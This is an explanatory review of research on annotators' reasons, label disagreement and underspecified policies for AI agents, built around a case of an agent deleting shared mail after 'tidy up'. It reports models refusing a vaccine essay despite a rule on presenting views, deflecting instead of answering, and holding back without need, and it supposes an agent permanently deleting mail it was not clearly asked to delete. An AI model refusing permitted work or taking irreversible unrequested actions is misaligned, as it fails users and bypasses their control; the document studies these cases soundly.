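An annotator could record a reason in five short fields. Two of the ten might fill them in like this:

| Field | Annotator who says "ask" | Annotator who says "act" |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Ask for permission | Act |
| Deciding fact | The deletion is permanent | The team keeps a copy of its mail |
| Rule relied on | Ask before destroying the only copy | Ask before destroying the only copy |
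| Missing information | Whether a copy exists | None |
| What would change the label | Learning that a copy exists | Learning that no copy exists |

The case description doesn't mention a copy, so the record reveals that the second annotator has assumed one.

The deciding fact also shows when an annotator has misread the case, as when one writes "the messages go to the Trash." The rule shows whether the annotator applied the written policy or a personal one. The last field is especially useful because the developer can test it by showing the annotator an altered version of the case and seeing whether the label changes.

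This format is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested as a whole. Most research on recorded reasons uses a simpler task, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The findings may not fully apply to decisions about agents, where annotators also weigh risks and permissions.

### How often labels and reasons come apart

Annotators in this research often choose the same label for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) introduced LiveNLI, a set of 122 sentence pairs for which annotators explained each label as they gave it. On 16 of the pairs, about 13%, annotators gave very different reasons for the same label.

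Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in the LiveNLI and VariErr NLI datasets into eight types and measured how much annotators' types overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. In VariErr NLI, the overlap was 0.76 when all four annotators gave the same label and 0.50 when their labels covered all three options. In LiveNLI, the two scores were closer, at 0.62 and 0.54, so agreement on a label was only a weak sign that annotators had reasoned alike. Annotators could also give the same reason for different labels. For example, two might both point out that a text didn't mention something, but one would conclude that it contradicted the claim while the other chose "neither".

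*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares the reasons the same people gave for a claim when the evidence was a text and when it was a picture. The researchers selected 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two versions. When annotators kept the same label, they gave a similar reason in 234 comparisons and a different one in 157, or about 40%. That rate is probably higher than usual because of how the items were selected.

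### Free text or a fixed list

Free text lets annotators give reasons that the developer didn't anticipate, but someone has to sort the answers before anyone can count them. Sorting can be fairly reliable. Two trained students sorted 100 explanations from each of Hong and colleagues' datasets into eight types, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 on LiveNLI and 0.79 on VariErr NLI. But these types describe ways of reading a sentence, such as relying on word meaning or background knowledge. Reasons about authority and risk may be harder to sort.

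A fixed list of reasons is quicker to fill in and easier to count. But it can push annotators into categories that don't fit, as happened when language models had to choose an outlook for every Nepali comment. Annotators who had no reason can also pick a respectable one from the list. The response options are already a crude list of reasons, since "ask for permission" and "ask for a fact" imply different problems. Pochampally's students had low agreement on which way of holding back was right.

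Highlighting the decisive words is even quicker, but less informative. *LiTEx* (2025), which introduced the eight types, shows that people can highlight the same words and give different explanations. In the mailbox case, two annotators could both highlight "permanently", one because the user never authorised permanent deletion and the other because nobody can undo it.

A sensible compromise is to collect free-text reasons in a pilot, build a list from them, and keep an "other" option with space to write. *LiTEx* built its types from one dataset, and Hong and colleagues could apply them to two more, although the most common type differed. A list can therefore be reused even when the mix of reasons changes.

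### Explaining a label, then checking it

*VariErr NLI* was the first dataset designed to separate errors from legitimate variation by having annotators explain their labels and later review the explanations. Its four annotators could give each of the 500 items more than one label, and they wrote a sentence to support each label. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 explanations without names attached and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

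In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. Two answered "neither" because the text gives no upper limit, and everyone later accepted their explanations. A third said that it follows, but everyone later rejected that explanation, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth said the text contradicts the claim because it mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected the explanation, but two others accepted it. "Contradicts" counts as an error under the rule, which gives annotators the final say on their own explanations, but a majority vote among the other annotators would have kept it.

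| | Explanations kept | Distinct labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their author | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The rise to 0.69 is unsurprising, because removing labels that other annotators reject will almost inevitably leave labels on which they agree. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence that some disagreement was error, because annotators decided which of their own labels to withdraw. However, they had just read everyone else's explanations, and some may have given way to an apparent majority. Items still had 1.50 labels on average after this check, so plenty of disagreement remained.

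Explanations also helped to locate errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how likely they were to be wrong and scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when the real errors come near the top. A random order would score 14.7. Ranking labels by how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen them scored 32.5, ranking by the votes of the four annotators scored 40.8, and ranking by the other annotators' approvals of each label's explanations scored 46.5. The approvals of a few annotators therefore located errors better than the votes of a large crowd, but they were still far from reliable, since only 47 of the 100 labels they ranked as most suspect were errors.

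### How much depends on who checks

Chew and colleagues found that the result of this kind of check depends heavily on the checker. Using a model, they estimate that a checker of average strictness would accept about 90% of explanations, one who is one standard deviation stricter about 76%, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. Who wrote the explanation made hardly any difference. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's explanations more often than their general strictness would predict, which suggests that they read the sentences in similar ways.

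Annotators also differ in how willing they are to withdraw their own labels. A typical annotator would withdraw about 7% of them, a more self-critical one about 21%, and a less self-critical one about 2%. An annotator who never admits a mistake will therefore appear to hold many legitimate minority views. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but a developer should at least compare withdrawal rates before treating every label an annotator keeps as a considered view.

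Checking explanations is slow, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to both write and check explanations for the same 500 items. The models could leave a label unexplained, but three of the four explained all three labels for virtually every item, whereas the human annotators had together supported an average of 1.76 labels per item. Models that scored their own explanations one at a time rated nearly all of them highly. One model's average score was 0.85 out of 1, but it fell to 0.65 when the model could compare the explanations for the same item.

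Dropping low-scoring explanations generally brought the mix of labels closer to that of the 100 crowd workers. Zuo and colleagues also report that removing errors found by models improved later training more than removing errors found by people. They measured improvement by how closely the trained model matched human label distributions, so the result doesn't show that the models had found real annotator mistakes. In the mailbox case, a model could probably write a fluent defence of either "ask" or "act". A plausible reason written by a model is therefore only weak evidence that a label is right, and it isn't evidence that any person holds that view.

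### Learning how each annotator explains

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, asked whether people explain their labels consistently. They used *VariErr NLI* and a set of question pairs rated for similarity from −5 to 5. Each dataset had four annotators. For *VariErr NLI*, a classifier identified the annotator from one label and explanation, with much of the item's content filtered out, about 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When it averaged 50 of an annotator's responses, it was right 96.4% of the time.

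Each annotator's explanations therefore have recurring features, which meets one condition for treating variation as signal. But these features may reflect writing style rather than the annotator's principles. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words such as "may" and "might". The classifier still identified annotators almost perfectly after the researchers removed whatever simple style features could predict. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the classifier picks up both ways of reasoning and habits of writing.

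They then trained language models to imitate each annotator. Their method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), starts from a model already trained on the target annotator's responses. It then applies direct preference optimization to pairs of real responses to the same item. The target annotator's response, z⁺, is the preferred one, and another annotator's, z⁻, is the alternative. The loss for each pair is

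L = −ln logistic(β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

where r is how much the log-probability of a response has risen since this stage of training began, and β is a fixed setting. The alternative isn't wrong, only less typical of the target annotator. On *VariErr NLI*, both responses in a pair had the same label, so the model could reduce the loss only by learning how the explanations differed.

The table gives results for the model Qwen3-4B. "Identified" is how often a language-model judge picked the intended annotator from four, given a single response.

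| Method | *VariErr NLI*: correct label | *VariErr NLI*: identified | Question pairs: exact score | Question pairs: identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Training on the annotator's responses | 63.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 45.5% | 56.0% |

CAPO made the explanations more recognisable without making the labels much better or worse. Two people who reviewed 50 *VariErr NLI* examples also ranked CAPO above the other methods. But the judge identified the right annotator for only about a third of the *VariErr NLI* responses, and the model's label matched the annotator's less than two thirds of the time. A developer couldn't rely on such a model to predict why a particular person would want an agent to ask. CAPO also needs hundreds of explained labels from each annotator, so developers would still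 have to collect reasons.

### Inferring rules from labels alone

Annotator Policy Models avoid that burden by inferring each annotator's rules from labels the annotator has already given. Oesterling and colleagues developed these models for judgments of whether a text is safe.

The method first describes each text by the concepts it contains. Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a large safety dataset. They removed near-duplicates and merged similar entries, which left 483 concepts such as "ammunition". They then used an automatic comparison of meanings to mark about ten concepts as present in each text. The concepts are meant to be factual, so a text either mentions a weapon or doesn't, and annotators differ only in how they react to the mention.

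A simple model then learns which concepts lead a particular annotator to say "unsafe". One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more, adds up the weights and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough. The other learns rules made of ANDs and ORs. Both predict "safe" unless some concept counts against the text. For an agent, a rule might be to act without asking unless the action involves (permanent deletion AND a shared mailbox) OR (a payment AND a new recipient).

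Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on labels from five language models. They summarise its accuracy as above 80%, but their detailed results range from 71% to 83% on the part of BeaverTails they used and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The AND/OR rules identified only 47% to 78% of the "unsafe" labels on BeaverTails and 48% to 62% on WildGuardMix. In escalation decisions, the missed cases would be those where the annotator wanted the agent to ask but the agent would act under the inferred rule.

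In a controlled test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly relied on drugs for the first copy and weapons for the second. The method can therefore recover a large, deliberate difference that matches its concepts. It may do worse on subtle differences, or on ones that its concepts don't describe.

They also ran counterfactual tests, in which GPT-4o edited texts that an annotator model had labeled unsafe, changing them as little as possible so that the inferred rule would no longer apply. If the rule reflected what drove the label, the annotator model should label the edited text safe. The rule and the annotator model agreed on a majority of the edited texts. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on unchanged texts, but some edits did not test the rule cleanly. Replacing a dangerous item with a harmless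 one could change an annotator's label for several reasons, and sometimes GPT-4o only added a note that the text was fictional.

### Deflections and follow-up questions in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 annotators each judged the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. The users were often provocative, but annotators were supposed to judge only whether the chatbot's response was safe. They added concepts for what the user and the chatbot were each doing, such as asking a follow-up question, and compared the rules learned from each annotator's labels with those learned from experts' labels.

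Some annotators labelled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding of the task. Others labelled a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. Still others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, apparently because the questions invited the user to continue. In Oesterling and colleagues' examples of these patterns, the experts had labelled the response safe.

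The objections to deflection and follow-up questions concern abstention because a chatbot that changes the subject has declined to answer, and one that asks a question may be trying to find out what the user wants. If a developer trains on an "unsafe" label without the annotator's reason, the system may learn to avoid the topic altogether, although the annotator might have wanted an explicit refusal or a correction.

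Oesterling and colleagues also compared groups of annotators. One rule, learned from the majority labels of millennials but not from those of older annotators, marked a response as unsafe when a kind, empathetic chatbot changed the subject after a false claim. It applied to a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. The researchers don't claim that age causes such differences, and an example like this is better treated as a question to ask annotators than as a finding about a generation.

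### Whether an inferred rule is a reason

An inferred rule describes when an annotator chooses a label, but not the annotator's reason for choosing it. An annotator who rejects deflections might believe that silence endorses a false claim, that users deserve a straight answer, or that the written policy requires a refusal. Each belief would produce the same rule. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why.

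The rule also depends on which cases the annotator saw. If every permanent deletion in a dataset involved a shared mailbox, no method could tell from the labels whether the annotator cared about permanence or sharing. The altered mailbox cases in the table at the start of this section would separate some of these explanations, but only if the dataset included them. Missing facts are even harder to identify. For example, a model given only the text can't find the assumption that a team keeps a copy of its mail, because that assumption isn't in the text.

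Rules inferred from existing labels are most useful for deciding which annotators to question and which labels to ask them about. For example, a developer could find that three annotators choose "act" whenever the user has asked for some kind of clean-up, then ask those three to explain a few of their labels.

### Whether stated reasons are reliable

The main reason to prefer inferred rules is that people may not know why they chose a label. Oesterling and colleagues cite a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people often can't report their own mental processes accurately and produce a plausible story afterwards. The annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* who kept their label but changed their reason may have found new evidence for the same conclusion, or they may have settled on an answer and defended it with whatever evidence was available. We can't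 tell which from their explanations alone.

Collecting the reason along with the label, as LiveNLI and *VariErr NLI* did, at least means annotators don't have to reconstruct a judgment they made weeks ago. But it doesn't prove that the reason caused the label. *VariErr NLI* tests whether an explanation makes sense for its label, and a good rationalisation would also pass that test.

A developer can test an annotator's stated reason by treating it as a prediction. If an annotator says that a missing copy is the only thing that would make them choose "ask", the developer can later show them a version of the case with no copy, mixed in with other cases. If they still choose "act", the stated reason was incomplete or wrong. Oesterling and colleagues used the same counterfactual test on models.

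A reason can also be useful when it didn't cause the label. Someone deciding whether agents may delete shared mail needs arguments to assess, and an argument can be sound even if the annotator thought of it after choosing the label. But the true cause matters more for predicting what an annotator will do next.

### The cost of asking, and its effect on the label

The *VariErr NLI* annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or nearly five minutes per item across both rounds. At that rate, three annotators would need about 2,460 hours to explain and check 10,000 cases, or about 123 hours for a random 5% sample. Asking only about cases on which annotators have already disagreed would make better use of the time, but they would then be explaining their labels after the fact. A developer could instead ask for reasons when annotators label the random sample and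 the types of case that caused disagreement in a pilot.

Having to give a reason may also change the label. The clearest evidence for this comes from language models. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The table shows how two models' mistakes changed when they reasoned before deciding.

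| Model | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | 47.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 73.2% | 18.8% |

Reasoning made Qwen speak much less often and GPT-5.1 speak more often, so asking for reasons doesn't consistently make models more cautious. The figures for wrongly staying silent rest on few cases, because moments that call for speaking are rare. Mendi and Bent also warn that common tests of whether a model's reasoning drove its decision can mislead, partly because removing the reasoning can change how the model decides. These results don't show that human annotators would react the same way, but developers who use models as annotators shouldn't assume that labels with and without reasons are interchangeable.

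For people, the change could be an improvement, because an annotator who has to name the deciding fact may notice the word "permanently". But someone who has to justify a label could also choose whichever one is easier to defend, and "the agent should have asked" is usually easier to defend than "it was fine to delete". A developer can see whether labels change by recording each label before asking for the reason, letting annotators revise it, and keeping both versions. But annotators who expect the question may label differently from the start.

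Randomly assigning annotators to label with or without giving reasons would measure the whole effect of requiring reasons. If 60% said "ask" about the mailbox without giving a reason and 75% did when they had to give one, the developer would need to find out whether the extra votes came from more careful reading or from wanting an answer that was safer to defend. Until then, combining the two sets of labels would make the agent's training depend partly on how many annotators had to explain themselves.

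## What disagreement reveals about an underspecified policy

When annotators' recorded reasons show that they understood a case the same way and followed the same written rule but chose opposite labels, the developer should examine the rule. In the shared mailbox case, the rule requires the agent to ask before "any destructive step the user has not requested". Six annotators think a request to tidy up doesn't cover permanent deletion, four think it does, and the wording supports either reading.

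### A definition

A policy is underspecified for a case if two careful readers with the same facts can use its text to justify conflicting labels. Disagreement doesn't show that the policy is underspecified if it arises because an annotator missed a word such as "permanently" or ignored a rule that seemed too cautious.

The definition applies to a policy and a case together. The mailbox rule leaves open whether the assistant must ask before acting on "tidy up", but it doesn't require the assistant to ask if the user writes "permanently delete these 40 messages".

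It also needs a standard for what counts as support. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for AI systems with statutes. The paper calls an interpretation reasonable if it relies on the rule's wording, has a legal or practical justification, and contains no contradictions. Both readings of "tidy up" meet this standard, but reading it as permission to forward the messages to a stranger would not.

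Annotators' votes alone cannot establish whether a policy is underspecified. Ten annotators may all say "ask" out of habit although the text supports "act" equally well, and careless annotators can split on a clear rule. Someone has to check which labels the policy's text supports.

Several other problems can look like underspecification or cause it:

| Problem | Example | Is the policy underspecified? |
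|---|---|---|
| Vague word | "Destructive" has no sharp boundary | Only for borderline cases, such as a Trash folder that empties itself tomorrow |
| Conflict between rules | "Ask before permanent deletion" and "Never interrupt a clean-up" | Yes, where both apply and neither has priority |
| Missing rule | The policy covers files and payments but not email | Yes, unless a default covers everything else |
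| Deliberate discretion | "For recoverable changes, the agent may ask or act" | No, because both responses comply |
| Missing fact | The description omits whether the team has a copy of its mail | No, if stating the fact settles the label |

Discretion is easy to mistake for underspecification because annotators who choose the response they prefer will split in both cases. Asking them which responses the policy permits helps distinguish the two. If everyone agrees that the agent may either ask or act, the policy grants discretion. If six annotators think the policy prohibits acting without asking and four think it allows it, the policy is underspecified.

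Missing facts, which were associated with more disagreement among HealthBench's physicians, need similar care. The agent may be unable to find out whether the team has a copy. That uncertainty is then part of a full description of the case, and a policy that doesn't cover it may be underspecified for that case.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar definition for tests of agents, in which a loophole is a point where a policy is silent, contradictory or inconsistent, so that a competent agent could justify more than one action. If one model escalates and another proceeds, a test with a single reference action counts one of them as wrong.

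### Two hard instructions

"Escalate when appropriate" gives annotators almost no guidance. An annotator who says "ask" about the mailbox can argue that asking was appropriate, and one who says "act" can argue that it wasn't. The instruction is underspecified for nearly every case people disagree about. Changing it to "escalate when the agent considers it appropriate" would explicitly give the agent discretion. Asking and acting would then both comply, so the labels could no longer show whether the agent had followed the policy.

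The policy "Avoid needless interruptions, but confirm risky actions" is consistent, because a question that prevents a serious mistake isn't needless. Many cases are clear under this policy. For example, the agent should ask before sending a large payment to an unknown account, but not before moving a thumbnail to the Trash.

The mailbox case falls in between. Some annotators may treat "confirm risky actions" as an exception that applies whenever there is a real risk. Others may think they should weigh the risk against the inconvenience of asking. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the team still wants some of the messages, the first group would choose "ask", while the second might choose "act".

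### Searching a published specification for gaps

Developers can look for such cases before users encounter them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement among models to search for them in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of the scores across models for each value, and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement.

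They then had three evaluator models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) check the answers of five OpenAI models against the full specification. If the five answers differ widely and the specification is clear, at least one should usually comply. If the evaluators flag all five as noncompliant, the specification may contain requirements that no answer can meet.

| 1,000 scenarios from each group | All five answers pass | All five answers flagged |
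|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

In a finer comparison, the evaluators flagged all five answers in 0.7% of the low-disagreement scenarios and 9.7% of the high-disagreement ones. Looking for disagreement therefore makes it much easier to find scenarios where every answer is flagged, but disagreement proves little about any one scenario, since at least one answer passed in about nine tenths of the high-disagreement scenarios. Some requests may also be so difficult that the models disagree and all answer poorly, even under a clear policy.

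Reading the flagged scenarios is more informative. In some, refusing conflicted with the instruction to assume good intentions, while complying conflicted with safety restrictions. In another, a user wanted to build tools for self-defence. Every model declined to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and all the answers were labelled as passing. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues consider this a lack of detail. Because the labels don't conflict, it isn't underspecification as defined here. The developer may still want a rule about what a refusal should offer.

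The evaluators also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, they agreed on about 72% of judgments on average, compared with 52% expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers, while the other two flagged about 36%, so some of the disagreement came from Claude being stricter. But the researchers checked examples and attributed most of the disagreement to different interpretations.

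In one example about referral to a professional, a user asked for a bank's loan-approval formula, and the model gave a simplified educational version. The o3 evaluator flagged the answer because it didn't recommend a qualified adviser, which the rule on regulated advice requires. Claude treated the answer as education and passed it. A developer could resolve the disagreement by stating whether the rule covers general explanations of financial methods.

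### How much longer definitions help

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested whether more detailed definitions reduce disagreement. They replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech with long documents called constitutions. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines and includes required elements, an order for checking them, exclusions and worked examples.

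Six models labelled about 1,200 real chatbot conversations per category under each definition. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations a model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone intended harm. Berlin and Swanda weighted the figures to match the low rate of harmful content in ordinary use.

| Model | Category | Paragraph | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 |
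| GPT-5.4 | Non-violent crime | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hate speech | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Harassment | 40.4 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.4 Mini showed the largest reduction in disagreement in the study, at 57-fold. Part of the reduction may be due to harassment being rare, at under 1% of conversations. The long document excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI, so fewer conversations count as harassment, which by itself lowers raw disagreement. Berlin and Swanda report no chance-corrected figure that would separate this effect from that of clearer boundaries.

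The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times, counting judgments of intent and of harmful content separately. Berlin and Swanda examined a random sample of these disagreements and found that in most cases each model cited a different provision of the same document. For example, one provision could cover slurs while another excludes educational discussions, leaving it unclear how to label a slur in an educational discussion. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document didn't specify. Adding provisions can therefore resolve old conflicts but create new ones where the provisions overlap.

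Berlin and Swanda compared disagreements among human annotators with the policy's text and found that they had different causes. In two cases, only one of four annotators flagged the request. The first was a request to download a copyrighted film for free. The policy lists piracy as a crime, and the other three annotators had either made an error or ignored a rule they disliked. The second was a request for an article claiming that the Armenian Genocide's death toll was inflated. The policy didn't mention genocide denial, so that disagreement revealed a gap in it.

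This research covers only content moderation. A long policy on when agents should ask permission might reduce disagreement less, because whether to ask often depends on what a particular user wants.

### Measuring ambiguity through concrete cases

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure a policy's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it. Each annotator answers whether the policy permits an action and, separately, whether it prohibits the action. If q is 1 for "yes, it permits this" and q′ is 1 for "yes, it prohibits this", and "no" counts as 0 in each case, the annotator's judgment is

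x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2

The disagreement on a case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

where x̄ is the average judgment. The policy's score is the average of d across cases, from 0 for complete agreement to 1.

In the mailbox case, suppose six of ten annotators think the rule prohibits deleting without asking and the other four think it permits this. Then x̄ is 0.4 and d is 0.96. If all ten instead think the rule does neither, each x is 0.5 and d is 1.

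The measure separates these two situations by dividing d into two parts:

d = (average of 4x(1 − x) across annotators) + 4s²

Here s² is the variance of x between annotators. The average measures how undecided individual annotators are, and 4s² measures how much they differ. The six-to-four split comes entirely from differences between annotators, while the unanimous uncertainty comes entirely from each annotator being undecided.

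A developer should keep the two original answers as well as the score x, because x is 0.5 whether both answers are "no" or both are "yes". Two "no" answers suggest a missing rule, while two "yes" answers suggest a conflict between rules.

Dong and colleagues tested the measure with 20 university policies on speech and 20 real campus controversies. Thirty US adults, balanced by political party, judged each policy. The researchers also had a language model play 30 different stakeholders and judge the same cases. Across the 20 policies, the simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48.

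Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. Dong and colleagues built another set of policies whose decisive wording hid disagreement about cases, and direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. They designed that set to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But "tidy up" sounds simple, and a developer might not notice its ambiguity until annotators have to decide whether it covers permanent deletion.

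### When models can stand in for people

To show that a policy is underspecified, a developer needs two readings that the text supports. Either people or models can produce them, because anyone can check them against the text. Models are well suited to this search, since they can apply a long policy to thousands of cases. But the evidence for using models to estimate how often people would disagree is weak. The correlation of 0.48 is based on only 20 policies, so its 95% interval is wide, running roughly from 0.05 to 0.76.

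Models can also agree where people don't. In Pochampally's study, every model treated the absence of a request as a strong reason to hold back, while the students were divided. Berlin and Swanda compared three annotators with three models applying the same documents to 392 test conversations. On non-violent crime, the annotators were not unanimous on about 30% of conversations, compared with about 8% for the models. Some of that gap came from annotators overlooking written rules, so the models were probably more useful for finding defects in the text, but they would have been a poor guide to what annotators would do.

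Models can also disagree because one of them has limited ability. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus in Berlin and Swanda's study, GPT-5.4 Nano flagged too much, often because it matched harmful words and ignored the exclusions. The policy doesn't need to change if a stronger model follows it correctly.

*DRIP-R* (2026), a test of how agents handle retail returns under ambiguous policies, acknowledges that comparing models with human customer-service staff would help show whether a disagreement is specific to models. Until a developer makes this comparison, it is safer to use models only to find doubtful cases. The models should come from different companies, read the whole policy and cite the words they rely on. Annotators should then label the doubtful cases, along with a random sample of cases on which the models agreed, because annotators may disagree on some of those too.

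### What legal interpretation adds

He et al. distinguish ambiguity in how a rule is written from ambiguity in how people apply it. Legislatures and agencies can rewrite an unclear rule. Courts can't, but they follow principles of interpretation, precedents and an order of priority among laws. They may also strike down a criminal statute that is too vague.

To measure the problem for AI, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. Five models judged whether responses in real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. The five rules with the most disagreement included "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" and "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control", both of which could affect how often an agent escalates.

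Telling every model to use the same method of interpretation often reduced disagreement, but the best method differed between rules. The mailbox example suggests why. Under a narrow reading, only actions the user named count, so the agent should ask. A reading based on purpose could support either label, because the user wants a tidier mailbox but the rule is meant to prevent unwanted losses.

Applying a list of principles also requires a method for combining them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares ways of applying the same principles, such as a majority vote among the principles or a language model that reads the whole list. It treats disagreement between the methods as a measure of underspecification, without assuming that any method is wrong. Dong and colleagues report that these methods agreed only 73% of the time.

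He and colleagues also had models rewrite five unclear rules and measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of judgments for each label. Entropy is 0 for unanimity and 1 for an even split between two labels, and the mailbox vote gives 0.97. The average for one rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on 5,000 new conversations. The original required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the revision only prohibited promoting or condoning them.

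The revision made the judgments much more consistent, but it may have changed the rule. A chatbot that declines to discuss a cruel act, or deflects as some did in DICES, complies with the revision even though it has not obviously opposed the act. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the difference matters to developers who care about abstention because the revision makes silence acceptable. The judgments came from one model using 12 methods of interpretation, so they may understate how much independent readers would disagree.

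### One revision of the mailbox rule

The developer first has to confirm that the split comes from the policy. To do this, the developer adds to the case that no other copy of the messages exists, and the annotators relabel it. If the vote stays at six to four, uncertainty about other copies probably did not cause the split.

Each annotator then marks every response the policy permits and quotes the words that support it. Annotators can mark several responses because, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out, an ambiguous item can have more than one correct rating. In their answers, six annotators read "requested" as covering only actions the user named, while four read it as including whatever the task normally involves.

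The developer also checks the reference label, since it may be the part that is wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes audits of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, which found reference labels that contradicted the written policy. Here the policy really is unclear, so the person responsible for the product chooses a reading, records the reason and approves a new clause:

"When a user asks the agent to tidy, clean up or organise, it may move items to a folder from which the user can restore them for at least 30 days. It must ask before deleting anything permanently."

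*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* recommends fixing the policy instead of individual test cases, because if only the mailbox label were corrected, the same wording could cause problems in other cases. Annotators who weren't involved in the revision then label old and new cases. The table shows invented counts of how many of ten annotators think the policy requires the agent to ask. The last row applies Dong and colleagues' measure to the five cases, assuming that the remaining annotators think the policy permits acting.

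| Proposed action | Original rule | New clause | Clause with exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete the 40 messages after "tidy up" | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Move them to a recoverable Trash folder after "tidy up" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanently delete them after "permanently delete these" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanently delete cached thumbnails after "clean up" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Permanently delete duplicate messages after "clean up" | 3 | 10 | 5 |
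| Ambiguity score | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The clause settles the mailbox case, but the agent now also has to ask before deleting thumbnails that the computer can make again, which nobody thought necessary under the original rule. The developer therefore adds an exception for "files that the computer can recreate without loss".

This settles the question of thumbnails but splits the annotators over duplicates. Five think a duplicate qualifies because the original remains, and five think it doesn't because a computer can't recreate an email. The developer needs another ruling, much as Berlin and Swanda did when two provisions applied to one conversation.

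The developer also has to compare the clause with the rest of the policy. If another rule requires the agent to delete customer mail after 90 days, an agent that asks and is told "no" can't follow both rules, so one needs priority. Models may have little trouble following a clear policy, since those in Pochampally's study followed explicit rules almost perfectly.

### Agreement on a bad rule

The clause without the exception has the best ambiguity score of the three versions, although it makes the agent ask about thumbnails. A rule that required the agent to ask before every action could score a perfect 0 but would be intolerable to use. A developer who revises a policy only to reduce disagreement may end up with a rule like this. More generally, He and colleagues note that consistent judgments don't guarantee that a rule matches what its author intended.

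Even if applied consistently, an early version of Berlin and Swanda's harassment document would have produced systematic mistakes. It excluded political criticism of public figures and missed 65% of the harassment in a test set. Of the 26 conversations it missed, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators considered 23 of the 26 to be harassment. Later revisions reduced the share missed to 48% without increasing false alarms.

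Agreement among models can likewise hide a conflict between requirements. All five OpenAI models in the stress test refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The evaluators flagged the refusals because the specification also requires models to present views from across the range of opinion. Some readers may well think refusing was right, but the models' agreement doesn't settle how this requirement fits with the one that supports refusing.

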